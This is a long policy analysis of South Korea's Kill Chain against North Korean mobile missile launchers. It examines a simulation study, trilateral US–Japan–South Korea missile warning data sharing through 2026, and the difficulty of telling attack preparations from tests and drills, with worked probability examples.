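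The search area depends on the time between the last sighting of the launcher and the weapon's arrival. If the commander takes three minutes to approve a strike and nobody is watching the launcher meanwhile, a five-minute flight becomes an eight-minute gap, and the search area grows from 20 square kilometers to 50. There is less to search if the launcher has to stay on roads. On a single road with no turnings, an 18-minute gap leaves 18 kilometers to check, nine in each direction, and this distance doubles rather than quadruples when the time doubles. The formula applies mainly while the launcher is driving out to fire or driving home, because once it parks to fire, its position is fixed until launch.

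A sensor that keeps the launcher in view removes most of the uncertainty if the weapon can receive a new position in flight. In Jung's study, the cruise missiles can do this but the ballistic missile cannot.

The other way to reduce the gap is to start closer. Jeong (2024), in *The Necessity of Preemptive Kill Chain Operations Using the F-35*, proposes keeping stealth fighters over the areas where the North is likely to launch. Jeong, a lieutenant colonel who wrote the paper at the Canadian Forces College, points to the 1991 Gulf War, when American F-117 stealth bombers flew more than 1,250 sorties without a loss. Most of their targets were fixed sites deep in Baghdad, however, and Jeong concedes that stealth aircraft could not completely neutralize the North's mobile launchers. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) is more optimistic about getting the aircraft in, calling the North's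 air defenses outdated and predicting that electronic attack would blind much of the network within minutes. That would help once a war has begun, but jamming the radars before then would alert the North to the attack.

Patrolling all of North Korea would also take many fighters. A fighter covers about 50 kilometers in three minutes at Jung's cruise missile speed. Covering the country's roughly 120,000 square kilometers would take at least 16 circles of that radius, even without overlap. If each station needs three aircraft, one on watch, one in transit and one under maintenance, the patrol would need at least 48. South Korea had 40 F-35As in 2022 and planned to buy 20 more by 2028. In practice, planners would watch only some areas, and they would still need to know where launchers were most likely to be.

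### Jung's simulation

Jung, then a doctoral student at the Korea National Defense University, built the model on a 1995 study by Shaver and Mesic of RAND, an American research institute. They had calculated how much attacks on launchers would reduce the number of missiles an enemy could fire, using formulas, simulation and a Markov matrix. The matrix is a table of the chances that a launcher passes from one state, such as loaded, to another, such as destroyed. Jung added a missile defense that tries to shoot down the missiles that are still launched.

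The simulated enemy has 10 launchers and 100 ballistic missiles. In each round, every surviving launcher takes one missile to a firing position. South Korea finds 10 percent of the launchers on the way out and attacks them. The survivors fire and turn back to reload, and South Korea finds 70 percent of them because the launch has revealed where they are. The rounds continue until the enemy runs out of launchers or missiles. The computer draws a random number to decide the outcome of each attack. Jung combined three strike weapons with four sets of interceptors and ran each of the 12 combinations 1,000 times.

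| Strike weapon | Flight time | Targets lost during flight | Chance of a kill otherwise | Enemy missiles prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missile | About 18 minutes | 40% | 90% | About 55% |
| Ship-launched cruise missile | About 26 minutes | 50% | 90% | About 32% |
| Ballistic missile | 5 minutes or less | None | 25% | About 15% |

Every column except the last contains assumptions, and the weapons are invented examples rather than measured South Korean ones. Jung subtracted 10 percent of the targets for each five minutes of flight, reasoning that a crew needs about five minutes to start moving after a launch.

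The ballistic missile was the fastest weapon but performed worst because Jung assumed it was inaccurate. Half of its shots land more than 100 meters from the aim point, compared with three meters for the cruise missiles. No launchers escape while the ballistic missile is in flight, whereas 40 percent escape the air-launched cruise missile. But the cruise missile kills 90 percent of those that remain, so its overall chance of a kill is 54 percent, more than twice the ballistic missile's 25 percent. It would take about eight ballistic missiles to match the 90 percent chance that one cruise missile has against a stationary launcher, and Jung prices each ballistic missile at 4 billion won, twice as much as a cruise missile. The total cost of strikes and interceptors was about twice as high with the ballistic missile because more launchers survived to fire.

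This ranking depends heavily on the 100-meter figure. If shots scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r is 1 − 2^−(r/c)², where c is the radius that contains half the shots. A 25 percent chance of a kill then implies a warhead that destroys a launcher within about 64 meters. A fairly modest improvement in guidance, reducing c from 100 meters to about 61, would raise the chance to 54 percent, the same as the air-launched cruise missile's.

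Jung's model also omits the comparison in the decision-time table. It reduces a slow missile's chances but never rules the missile out, so in the model a cruise missile with an 18-minute flight can still destroy a launcher that would have fired after 16 minutes. The model therefore overestimates how well slow weapons perform in strikes before launch, though most of its successful strikes come after launch.

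Jung's ranking of the weapons is safer to rely on than the percentages, because a calculation from the same inputs gives the same ranking but different percentages. If a launcher survives the drive out with probability a and the drive home with probability b, it fires on average a/(1 − ab) missiles before South Korea destroys it, provided that the stock does not run out. For the air-launched cruise missile, Jung's inputs give a = 1 − 0.10 × 0.54 = 0.946 and b = 1 − 0.70 × 0.54 = 0.622. Each launcher should then fire about 2.3 missiles, which would prevent 77 percent of the attack rather than Jung's 55. The same calculation gives about 72 percent for the ship-launched missile and 50 percent for the ballistic one. Jung does not show the step that accounts for the difference.

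### The Scud hunt as a check

The result depends most on the figure of 70 percent for launchers found after launch, and the 1991 Gulf War gives some reason to doubt that figure. Iraq fired 88 Scuds from fixed sites and mobile launchers while coalition aircraft searched for the vehicles. Jung cites a 2001 RAND study by Rosenau, which found that the coalition could hardly ever detect a launcher before it fired. Even after a launcher had revealed its position by firing, the chance of accurately detecting it was only about 20 percent.

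Jung chose a higher number because sensors had improved. Fighters in 1991 carried limited equipment, and drones such as the Predator and Global Hawk came later. Jung also cites Roving Sands, a 1995 exercise in which US forces detected 85 percent of launchers. Drones surely help, but an exercise is weaker evidence than a war, and North Korea's tunnels and hills give launchers more cover than Iraq's open desert did. Replacing 70 percent with 20 in the formula above, with the same weapons, cuts the share of missiles prevented from 77 percent to 39.

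Israel's strike on Hezbollah on August 25, 2024, is a more encouraging case. Yang (2024), in *한국형 킬체인 갈 길 보여준 이스라엘* ("Israel Shows the Way for the Korean Kill Chain"), recounts that Israel attacked at 4:30 a.m. after learning that a surprise attack was imminent. Hezbollah still fired 320 rockets at 5:00, but they did little damage. Yang argues, plausibly, that the damage would have been worse without the strike. Still, hundreds of launches may follow even a preemptive strike that is widely regarded as successful. Israel could tolerate that many conventional rockets, but even a few nuclear missiles would be more than South Korea could tolerate.

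### More launchers, and more missiles on each

Jung also tested larger attacks. The share prevented stayed at about 54 percent when both launchers and missiles were tripled, to 30 launchers and 300 missiles, or quintupled, to 50 launchers and 500 missiles. When only the launchers were doubled, so that 20 of them shared 100 missiles, the share prevented by the best weapon fell from 55 percent to 13 percent.

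In the published figures, 10 launchers fired about 45 missiles, or 4.5 each, before South Korea had destroyed them all. Twenty launchers firing 4.5 each would use up 90 of the 100 missiles, so South Korea could destroy launchers just as effectively as before and still prevent only about 10 missiles from being fired. A strike after launch helps only if the launcher would have fired again, so its benefit depends on how many missiles are available per launcher.

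In the simulation, missile defense reduced the number of missiles that got through. With the best set of weapons, the two systems together stopped 96.7 percent of the missiles from 10 launchers and 93.6 percent of those from 20. With 20 launchers instead of 10, the number of missiles getting through rose from about three to about six, and the cost rose from 517 billion won to 996 billion. Jung assumed that the interceptors could handle every missile arriving at once, which might not be true of a large salvo.

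North Korea has changed its forces in the way that did the most harm in Jung's model. Its frontline units received 250 launchers in August 2024, five times as many as in Jung's largest case. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim, 2024) describes these launchers as nuclear-capable. Each carries four missiles, while Jung's carry one. A launcher that fires all four on its first trip has done most of its damage before South Korea gets its 70 percent chance of finding it.

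Only the strike before launch would help against such a salvo. With Jung's inputs, South Korea would find 25 of the 250 launchers on their way out and destroy 13 or 14 of them with air-launched cruise missiles, if the cruise missiles arrived in time. That would prevent about 54 of 1,000 missile launches. A perfect weapon that arrived instantly would prevent 100. Finding 30 percent of the launchers instead of 10 percent would prevent about 160, even with the same cruise missiles.

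## How South Korea, Japan and the United States share missile warning data

Most of the successful strikes in Jung's simulation depend on knowing where a missile was fired from. In practice, satellites and radars would provide that information. South Korea, Japan and the United States have shared their data on North Korean launches in real time since December 2023. They set up the system to track missiles in flight, so it provides no data before a missile's engine ignites.

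### One launch, several sensors

Suppose a launcher near Wonsan fires a missile 250 kilometers out over the East Sea, between Korea and Japan. American infrared satellites detect the hot plume within tens of seconds of ignition, according to Panda's *How Some U.S. Satellite Data Could Aid Japan and South Korea* (2023). Neither South Korea nor Japan had such satellites in 2023, and both relied mainly on radars on land and at sea. South Korea's military usually detects a launch within 30 seconds to a minute, according to Yang Nak-gyu's *What is the Source of Shared Information*.

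| Sensor | Operator | Reported range | Part of a flight toward Japan it covers best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | United States | All of North Korea | While the engine burns |
| Green Pine ground radar | South Korea | Over 600 km | The climb |
| TPY-2 radar at Seongju | United States | Over 800 km | The climb |
| Radars on Aegis destroyers | South Korea | Not given | Depends on the ship's position |
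| TPY-2 radars at Shariki and Kyogamisaki | United States | About 2,000 km | The top of the arc and the descent |
| Four ground radars | Japan | Over 1,000 km | The top of the arc and the descent |

The radar at Seongju, in the southeast of South Korea, belongs to a battery of Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), an American system that shoots down missiles late in their flight. The US military owns the two TPY-2 radars in Japan, as Army Technology reported when the military deployed the second, though Yang Nak-gyu counts them as Japanese.

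A long range on paper does not let a radar see a missile near the ground, because the earth curves away beneath the beam. At distance d, a radar at sea level can see nothing lower than about

h = d²/(2R)

where R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometers. Seongju is roughly 350 kilometers from Wonsan, so its radar can pick up the missile once it climbs above 10 kilometers. Kyogamisaki, on Japan's west coast, is roughly 780 kilometers away, and there the limit is about 48 kilometers. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly, which lowers both figures by about a quarter, while mountains in the way raise them.

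On a minimum-energy path this missile would peak at about 62 kilometers, and the radar at Kyogamisaki would detect only the top of the arc. A KN-23 that peaked at 40 kilometers would barely come into the radar's view. On a longer flight toward northern Japan, radars in Japan have the advantage. They can follow the missile much farther down than a South Korean radar 900 kilometers from the impact point, which loses it at a height of about 64 kilometers.

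### Estimating the launch and impact points

A single satellite measures the direction to a missile. A computer can extend that line to the earth's surface to find the launcher, but once the missile is well off the ground, one line is not enough to determine its height. A second satellite viewing from another angle provides the height, because the two lines cross at the missile. The first sighting may come when the missile is already several kilometers up, so the computer also has to trace its path back to the ground using a model of how such missiles accelerate.

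The satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, so a pointing error of a thousandth of a degree moves the estimated launch point by at least 600 meters.

The impact point depends on what the missile is doing when its engine stops. From then on a ballistic missile follows a predictable path, which is why forces can calculate where it will land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023). On a flat earth without air, a missile at height h₀ with upward speed u and horizontal speed w has a remaining flight time of

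t = (u + √(u² + 2gh₀))/g

and lands a distance w × t farther on. If the engine stops at 20 kilometers with both speeds at 1,000 meters per second, the missile flies for another 222 seconds and covers 222 kilometers. Overstating both speeds by 1 percent moves the predicted impact about four kilometers too far.

If a missile pulls up or glides in the atmosphere, radar operators have to keep tracking it and revise the prediction. Low-flying missiles of this kind can sometimes stay entirely below radar coverage.

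### The link activated in December 2023

The three countries' defense ministers announced on December 19, 2023, that their missile warning data link was fully active. Their *United States-Japan-Republic of Korea Trilateral Ministerial Joint Press Statement* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, cites recent tests but gives no results. Choi's *Explainer-US, Asian allies launch system to track North Korea missiles in real-time* quotes an interview in which South Korea's defense minister, Shin Won-sik, said the countries share each missile's launch site, flight path and impact point around the clock. Until then, the United States had passed such information to each ally separately. Yang Nak-gyu reported Shin as saying that all three had previously shared warning data together only during exercises, and mainly from sensors at sea. The new link added sensors on land.

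South Korea and Japan are not allied with each other, and officials thought a direct connection would be difficult. Two command systems already existed, one linking Japanese and US forces in Japan and the other linking South Korean and US forces in South Korea. Asia News Network's *Japan, South Korea eye radar link with US* described the plan to connect the two through US Indo-Pacific Command in Hawaii. A South Korean radar reading therefore goes from South Korea's missile defense center to a US center in South Korea, then to Hawaii, and then to US and Japanese forces in Japan. Japanese readings travel the other way.

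The ministers' statement covers detecting and assessing missiles. It does not create joint authority to sound sirens, fire interceptors or strike launchers, and those decisions stay with each country or with the US–South Korean alliance. It also does not specify whether the allies receive raw satellite readings. Panda had recommended giving them processed assessments, perhaps little more than the number of missiles and their likely type, because North Korean hackers had broken into sensitive South Korean military systems.

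### Ten years of agreements and objections

The arrangement dates from 2014, when the three countries agreed to share intelligence on North Korea's nuclear and missile programs, with the United States as the intermediary. In 2016 South Korea and Japan signed an agreement to exchange military secrets directly. Seoul announced in August 2019 that it would leave the agreement, during a dispute over Japanese export controls and compensation for wartime forced labor. It suspended that decision in November, hours before the agreement would have expired. President Yoon Suk Yeol fully restored the agreement in March 2023.

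The South Korean, Japanese and U.S. navies exchanged tactical data in August 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., Republic of Korea, and Japan Participate in Missile Defense Exercise* (2022). In Phnom Penh that November, the three countries' leaders said they intended to share missile warning data in real time, and they returned to the plan at Camp David in August 2023.

The case for sharing warning data rested partly on embarrassing mistakes. In February 2023 Japan first reported at least three North Korean missiles, then accepted South Korea's count of two. Two months earlier, Japan had counted one missile and South Korea two. In April 2022 neither country reported a test of two missiles that flew about 110 kilometers at low altitude, and the first public report came from US authorities in Guam. Panda, who collected these cases, argued that visible errors might give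 North Korea too much confidence in its missiles, or encourage it to launch more to probe its neighbors' sensors. The first concern is more persuasive, because North Korea has many other reasons to test and has kept testing since the link began.

Much of the opposition in Seoul came from progressives. Many of them saw Yoon's policy toward Japan, which ruled Korea as a colony until 1945, as an unjust concession, and closer military ties also conflicted with their hope of talks with the North. Japan's purchase of missiles that can reach North Korea adds a practical worry, since South Korean launch data could help Japan strike targets on the peninsula. The 2019 dispute gave officials in Tokyo reason to doubt that Seoul would stay in any agreement, and Panda notes Japanese concern about the country's own vulnerability to hackers. China has long alleged that Washington wants to use its allies'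 radars to defend the American homeland. Limiting the link to missiles launched from North Korea only partly addresses this complaint, because the same radars can track other missiles.

### Use and strain in 2025 and 2026

Panda told Choi in 2023 that a permanent mechanism would better withstand political change in South Korea or Japan. IGCC's *The Quiet Progress of Military Cooperation between South Korea and Japan* recounts that cooperation has so far continued, although all three countries have since changed leaders and South Korea now has a progressive government. In July 2025, senior officers from all three countries took part for the first time in an annual missile defense tabletop exercise in Hawaii, according to Scofield's *Pacific IAMD Center Hosts Sixth Annual Korea Tabletop Academy* (2025). The three-way field exercise Freedom Edge, which includes missile defense, began on schedule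 on September 7, 2026, although President Trump had just cut back US exercises with South Korea.

There is much less public evidence of how the link performs in a real launch. Diplomats from the three countries spoke by phone the day after the launches of August 20, 2026. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, Japan share information, discuss response to NK missile launch* (2026) mentions a standing channel for prompt information sharing after every ballistic missile launch, but does not describe the automated link or its speed. The same diplomats spoke again the day after the October 29 salvo, but next-day phone calls are a poor measure of a system meant to work in seconds.

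North Korea tested a rocket launcher and other weapons on June 25, 2026, and South Korea's military did not announce it that day, which raised doubts about how Seoul and Washington share warning data. IANS's *South Korea says closely coordinates with US after belated disclosure* (2026) quotes a defense ministry spokesperson who insisted that both allies had tracked the projectiles in real time between 7:27 and 8:20 a.m. The exact times suggest that someone was recording the event, but they do not show when South Korea received the data.

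The doubts arose because the United States had begun to restrict the intelligence it shared with South Korea. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean uranium enrichment plant. Washington regarded this as a leak and told Seoul in early April that it would limit satellite intelligence (Teo, 2026, *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains*). South Korea's top officer confirmed partial limits in October but said they had not affected the country's security posture.

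Accounts differ on how far the limits went. A South Korean military official told the broadcaster SBS that only missile intelligence was still arriving, including signs before a launch and the altitude, range and speed afterward. *U.S. North Korea Intelligence Sharing Limited to Missiles... Effectively Blocked* (Kim, 2026) reports the explanation that Washington could not cut off this part alone because it belonged to the three-way arrangement. Another official blamed the wars in Ukraine and Iran for drawing American satellites and agents away. South Korea's spy agency denied the next day that sharing was limited to missiles, according to *Spy agency denies report US only shares intelligence on NK missiles* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Seoul expect US intelligence sharing to 'fully normalize'* (Ji, 2026) reports that by December 4 Seoul expected sharing to return fully to normal.

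The three-way arrangement routes data through Hawaii to get around distrust between Seoul and Tokyo, so every exchange between the two now depends on American equipment. Its designers had not expected the distrust between Seoul and Washington in 2026, but if the military official was right, the arrangement protected missile warning from that quarrel.

The war with Iran also strained US missile defenses in South Korea. The THAAD battery's six interceptor trucks moved from Seongju to Osan Air Base, south of Seoul, in March, and all had returned by June 21, according to The Korea Times' *All 6 THAAD launchers return to Seongju from Osan* (2026). The US commander in South Korea told a Senate hearing in April that THAAD had stayed in the country but that munitions were waiting to be shipped out. Seol writes in *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance*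 that THAAD components and Patriot interceptors went to the Middle East. Both accounts can be true if the components were interceptors. In that case, the radar kept supplying data, but South Korea's defenders could shoot down fewer missiles with it.

### Three uses for the same data

Civil defense officials need a rough impact area quickly, and an error of four kilometers is tolerable if they are warning a whole city. The 250-kilometer flight in the example lasts about 226 seconds. If detection takes 30 to 60 seconds and an analyst then takes one or two minutes to assess the data, as Panda thought feasible in 2023, 46 to 136 seconds remain before impact. An automated link can save most of the analyst's one or two minutes, but officials also have to weigh the harm of a false alert.

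A cue from another radar lets an interceptor crew search a small patch of sky. If the cue places the missile to within five kilometers at a distance of 200 kilometers, the crew's radar has to search a patch about three degrees across, less than half a percent of a sector 90 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. That radar then has to track the missile continuously and closely enough to guide an interceptor, which is particularly important if the missile maneuvers.

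Forces hunting the launcher need to know the launch point much more precisely than civil defense officials need to know the impact point. Jung's figures imply that a ballistic warhead destroys a launcher within about 64 meters. If the launch-point estimate is off by up to a kilometer, the launcher could be anywhere in an area about 240 times as large as the one the warhead covers, even if it has not moved. That estimate is probably not precise enough to aim a missile, but it is good enough to direct a drone. Jung also assumed that a crew needs about five minutes to start moving after it fires, so a drone already nearby might still find the launcher at the site.

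### Too late for the first missile

Shared warning data cannot support a strike before launch, because the first warning comes up to a minute after the missile leaves the ground. Faster computers can shorten that delay, but the warning would still come after launch. The US Army's manual classes early warning as passive defense and strikes on missiles before launch as "attack operations". It describes attack operations as challenging before hostilities begin because of where the weapons are and the risk of escalation.

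Launch data can still help in a salvo, because one early missile heading for Seoul would confirm the attack. But the data give the position only of the launcher that fired, not of any still waiting to fire. Records of past tests can help analysts choose which roads and clearings to watch, though a crew in wartime may avoid any site it has used before.

The allies need intelligence other than missile warning data to find a launcher that has not fired. The American limits of 2026 applied to some of that intelligence, so Seoul could have lost some of its ability to anticipate launches while still receiving full warning of missiles in flight.

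## Telling attack preparations from tests, satellite launches and drills

By October 29, 2026, North Korea had launched ballistic missiles on 17 occasions that year, and none was an attack. Crews brought out launchers, readied missiles and fired them much as they would in a war. For the Kill Chain to work, someone has to distinguish preparations for an attack from preparations like these before the missile leaves the ground.

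### What analysts look for

Analysts compare what they see with what they would expect from a test, a drill and an attack. North Korea has never fired ballistic missiles at South Korea, so the attack column below is inferred.

| Sign | Test or drill | Attack | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch site | Often a familiar airfield or coast | Dispersed positions, perhaps familiar ones too | Sometimes |
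| Launchers moving | One to a dozen or so | Possibly many more, from several bases | Only if the attack is large |
| Fueling | Needed for older missiles | The same | No |
| Support vehicles | Crew trucks, perhaps cameras | Crew trucks, perhaps reload missiles | Slightly |
| Communications | Wartime network, used for practice | The same network | Rarely |
| Navigation warning | Usual for satellites, rare for missiles | None, or a false one | Slightly |
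| Leadership | Kim Jong Un often watches | Kim is probably in a shelter | Yes, if Kim is present |
| Wider mobilization | Little | Reserves, air defenses, evacuations | Best of all |
| Political context | Often tense | Probably tense | Rarely |

Fueling suggests that a launch is near but doesn't show its purpose, because a liquid-fuel missile needs fuel whichever way it will fly. A missile's upright position on its launcher doesn't show its direction either. Sometimes no launch follows. In May 1990 an American satellite photographed a crew setting up a modified Scud on North Korea's east coast. Later images showed that the missile was gone, but US sensors had detected no launch. Officials concluded that it had blown up on the pad, according to a press report quoted by CSIS.

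Crews also have to practice driving, so launchers regularly move around bases with training facilities when no attack is planned. At the Kal-gol base, for example, CSIS identified a figure-eight driving course, what appear to be four earth-walled positions for launcher training, and a building tall enough for a crew to raise a Scud indoors.

New construction can point to a test, because an attacker would have little use for a new site that satellites can photograph for weeks. Zwirko's *North Korea upgraded coastal missile site ahead of recent test launches* (2026) reports that satellite images show North Korea built launch facilities on a beach near Wonsan before Kim attended tests in the autumn. But a test can also be practice for war. North Korea said its October 3 launch was meant to train soldiers to handle a hypersonic missile, according to Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader oversees intermediate-range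 missile launch drill* (2026).

Launcher counts may be less reliable than they seem, because observers disagree even about the number of missiles they have tracked in flight. The United States, South Korea and Japan gave widely differing estimates of how many projectiles North Korea fired on October 29 (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea says it launched barrage of 600mm ‘Sniper’ rockets*).

Intercepted messages could reveal a launch order, but a drill may use the same network as a war. Janes reported that, according to North Korea, a salvo on May 30, 2024, used a fire-control system belonging to its "combined nuclear weapons management system". There may also be fewer messages to intercept in future, because a unit that already has the authority to release nuclear weapons needs less communication from Pyongyang just before a launch. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington research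 group, assesses that North Korea has changed its command structure so that Kim can delegate this authority.

Kim's presence is one of the better signs of a test, because he would be unlikely to stand near the launchers if he expected return fire. His absence is much weaker evidence of an attack, because crews often conduct tests without him.

The most useful signs lie outside the missile force. A government expecting war would probably call up reserves, disperse aircraft, put air defenses on alert and move officials into shelters, and a missile test requires none of this. However, North Korea could begin a war with fewer visible movements than most countries because most of its ground forces are already near the border. It might also take all these steps because it feared an attack by the allies.

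Political context is readily available but easy to misread. In September 2026 mines at the border injured three South Korean soldiers, and Seoul blamed the North, which denied responsibility. In late October North Korea said it would put new weapons on alert along the border. Associated Press journalists then saw North Korean artillery there that had not been visible before, and Kim made a surprise visit to China. The October 29 salvo from Wonsan followed within days, as ABC News' *North Korea fires missile barrage toward the sea* (2026) recounts. An analyst who had seen the launchers come out that morning could have made a reasonable case that an attack was starting. They were actually part of a weapons demonstration beside a drone exhibition, which Kim attended with his wife and daughter, as The Korea Times reported the next day.

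### Three launches and what observers concluded

Satellite launches are the easiest to recognize. On November 21, 2023, North Korea told Japan's coast guard that it would launch a satellite between November 22 and December 1, and named three sea areas where parts of the rocket might fall. The launch site, Sohae on the west coast, has a fixed pad that outsiders had photographed for years, and South Korea's defense minister had already predicted a launch by the end of the month. The rocket lifted off at about 10:43 that night, more than an hour before the announced period began, but the single large rocket, the known pad and the southward path all fitted the announced purpose. South Korea's military concluded that the satellite had reached orbit.

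North Korea usually gives ships no such notice before missile tests, so the lack of one is poor evidence of an attack. On October 12, 2026, South Korea detected a launch at about 9:20 a.m., according to The Korea Times' *US Pacific Command says N. Korea fired 2 ballistic missiles* (2026). The Japan Coast Guard issued its warning to ships at 9:40 and left the fields for the sea area and period blank.

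An unannounced North Korean missile test on August 12, 2026, remained hard to interpret even after the missile had landed. The public signs beforehand were mostly political. North Korea had fired another missile on August 6, and a large US–South Korean exercise was due to begin on August 17. The Korea Times' *N. Korea conducts another missile launch* (2026) called the second launch an apparent protest against the exercise. The Institute for the Study of War agreed that it was probably a political demonstration, but also suspected a test of a new missile. The missile flew about 700 kilometers and reached an altitude of 90 kilometers, compared with 50 to 60 for recent short-range missiles. Unusually, state media reported neither launch.

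The evidence for a new missile is weak. Missiles generally climb higher when they fly farther, as the institute acknowledges, and a government may stay silent to hide a failure as well as to protect a secret. The launch could also have been both a test and a protest. If analysts with a complete flight path could not determine its purpose, a commander watching the launcher beforehand would have had even less evidence to judge by.

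On March 14, 2026, North Korea fired a salvo of missiles and presented it as nuclear attack practice. Public signs of a growing force had appeared for weeks, but they did not indicate when the salvo would come. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) describes a January test of the KN-25, a short-range missile that North Korea calls a 600-millimeter rocket, from a new five-tube launcher. In February, officials presented 50 of these launchers to Kim. In the March salvo, twelve of the launchers fired one missile each. The Associated Press reported in The Durango Herald that South Korea's military detected about ten missiles leaving the Pyongyang area and that its national security council called them a provocation.

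Kim said the drill would give enemies within 420 kilometers "a deep understanding of the destructive power of tactical nuclear weapon", according to state media quoted by Euronews (2026). State media had similarly described a salvo in April 2024 as a simulated nuclear counterattack (Michigan Public, 2024). 38 North, however, stresses the conventional use of these missiles against airbases, radars and missile defenses. Its view is persuasive because the 50 new launchers can hold 250 missiles, far more than the number of nuclear warheads analysts think North Korea has.

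Before launch, the March salvo would have been the hardest of the three to tell from an attack, because it involved a dozen launchers and nuclear-capable missiles within range of Seoul. A drill on September 12 probably looked even more like an attack. It began at about 5:20 a.m., the day after the United States, South Korea and Japan finished a joint exercise, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea fires multiple short-range ballistic missiles toward East Sea* (2026). State media said five army units took part, with attack drones, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and large rockets, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea held live-fire drills involving artillery and missiles, KCNA says* (2026). A real attack would probably use a similar mix of weapons to overload the South's defenses.

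### Why the warhead stays hidden

Analysts who identify a missile can rarely tell what warhead it carries. The warhead sits inside the nose, and a KN-25 also travels inside a launch tube. Nuclear material gives off radiation, but the intensity falls with the square of the distance. Distance alone would reduce the radiation reaching a detector 10 kilometers away to a millionth of the level at 10 meters, and air absorbs most of what remains. Satellites and drones therefore cannot detect a nuclear warhead on a launcher. Analysts must rely on indirect signs, such as a guarded convoy from a suspected warhead store, which North Korea could fake or avoid.

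Missiles in the same family can carry different kinds of warhead. Yi mentions a cluster warhead for the KN-23 and a 2.5-ton warhead for another missile in the same series. Even after a launch, the missile type is sometimes uncertain. The Korea Times reported in *N. Korea fires unidentified projectile toward East Sea* (2026) that on November 4, 2026, South Korea's military was still working out which missiles the North had fired that morning and whether it had fired more than one type.

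Suppose, as an invented example, that 25 of the 250 missiles on the new launchers were nuclear. If North Korea spread them at random, roughly 20 of the 50 launchers would carry at least one. If it loaded them five to a launcher, only five launchers would. The two arrangements look the same from outside, so an attacker who wanted to destroy every nuclear missile would have to strike all 50 launchers.

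North Korea also appears to be mixing nuclear-capable launchers with ordinary artillery near the border. The Institute for the Study of War cites a South Korean government institute's study of more than 150 North Korean military activities there since 2024. It concludes that this mixing could force South Korea to expand its target list in a nuclear crisis. In a conventional war, it could make South Korea reluctant to attack an artillery unit for fear of provoking nuclear retaliation.

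### How far to trust an alarm

No single sign is decisive, so a commander has to decide how much to believe an alarm. That depends on how accurate the detector is and on the base rate, which is how often activity that looks like attack preparation is real, before considering any new evidence. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, combines the two.

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector catches 95 percent of real attack preparations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless launcher movements. In peacetime there is one real preparation for every 1,000 harmless movements. Among 100 real cases and 100,000 harmless ones, the detector raises 95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. About 9 percent of the alarms (95 of 1,095) are correct.

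In a crisis, one movement in ten might be a real attack preparation. Out of 1,000 movements, 100 would then be attack preparations and 900 would be harmless. The same detector would raise 95 correct alarms and nine false ones, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be correct.

The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (share of real cases caught ÷ share of harmless cases flagged)

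Here an alarm from the detector multiplies the odds by 95. Before the alarm, the odds are 1 to 1,000 in peacetime and 1 to 9 in the crisis.

| Chance of a real preparation before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,001 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 3 | 98% |

Even if the detector caught every real preparation instead of 95 percent, a peacetime alarm would be right only about 9 percent of the time. To raise that to 91 percent, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 11,000. With the original false-alarm rate, the figure would also reach 91 percent if leaders raised their prior estimate of the chance that Kim is preparing an attack from one in 1,001 to one in ten. Political judgment about that chance can therefore matter more than the quality of the sensors.

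That judgment is hard to check. Two advisers who trust the detector equally, but start by putting the chance of an attack at one in 100 and one in ten, will put it at 49 and 91 percent after the same alarm. The launch record does little to settle their disagreement. If one launch in six were an attack, 17 launches in a row would still be harmless about 5 percent of the time. Adding earlier years would rule out a rate that high for ordinary times, but the advisers need the rate in a crisis, and there are few past cases of that.

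Leaders can also count the same evidence twice. If they raised their estimate to one in ten because they heard that launchers were moving, they should not raise it again when the detector flags those movements.

A crisis may also make the detector less accurate. A government that feared a preemptive strike would have reason to disperse its launchers early, and these defensive movements closely resemble preparations for an attack. The 91 percent figure assumes that harmless launchers behave in a crisis as they do in peacetime, which is doubtful. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of harmless movements instead of 1 percent, an alarm in the crisis would be right only about 35 percent of the time.

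### Decoys and attacks disguised as drills

Some objects resemble launchers by accident. In November 2017 and April 2018, satellite images of Kal-gol showed what looked like two launchers under camouflaged tarps. CSIS considered it highly unlikely that North Korea would leave launchers in the open for five months and concluded that the tarps probably covered building supplies. An officer with four minutes to decide could not compare images taken months apart, as the CSIS analysts could.

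Decoys are harder to dismiss. Iraq deployed dummy Scud launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, and United Nations inspectors later said they could not tell the best of them from real ones beyond about 25 yards. Suppose that in the invented crisis North Korea puts out ten good decoys for every real launcher preparing to fire. The detector flags 950 of the 1,000 decoys, along with the 95 real launchers and nine harmless ones. The chance that a flagged vehicle is a real launcher preparing to fire falls from 91 percent to 9 percent, the same as in peacetime.

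Longer observation can expose a decoy. A wooden or inflatable dummy is cheap, but one that drives, gives off engine heat and travels with support trucks costs much more. Watching for these features leaves less time to decide whether to strike, so a decoy may be useful to the North even if analysts eventually identify it.

North Korea could also disguise an attack as a drill. Egypt did this in 1973, when it massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, after earlier exercises had passed without a war. Israeli intelligence saw much of the buildup but rated war unlikely until hours before the attack, mostly because it had started from the assumption that Egypt was unlikely to attack. North Korea said after the March 2026 salvo that it would hold such strike drills frequently, according to 38 North. Each harmless drill makes it more reasonable to dismiss the next movement of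 launchers, even if that movement precedes an attack.

### Many signs at once

A defender of the Kill Chain can reply that no commander would act on one alarm, and that many independent signs can justify high confidence even when preparations for an attack were unlikely to begin with. Suppose each of four independent signs appears in half of real attack preparations and in 5 percent of harmless cases. Each sign then multiplies the odds of a real preparation by ten, so all four multiply them by 10,000. If the peacetime odds are 1 to 1,000, seeing all four signs raises the chance of a real preparation to about 91 percent.

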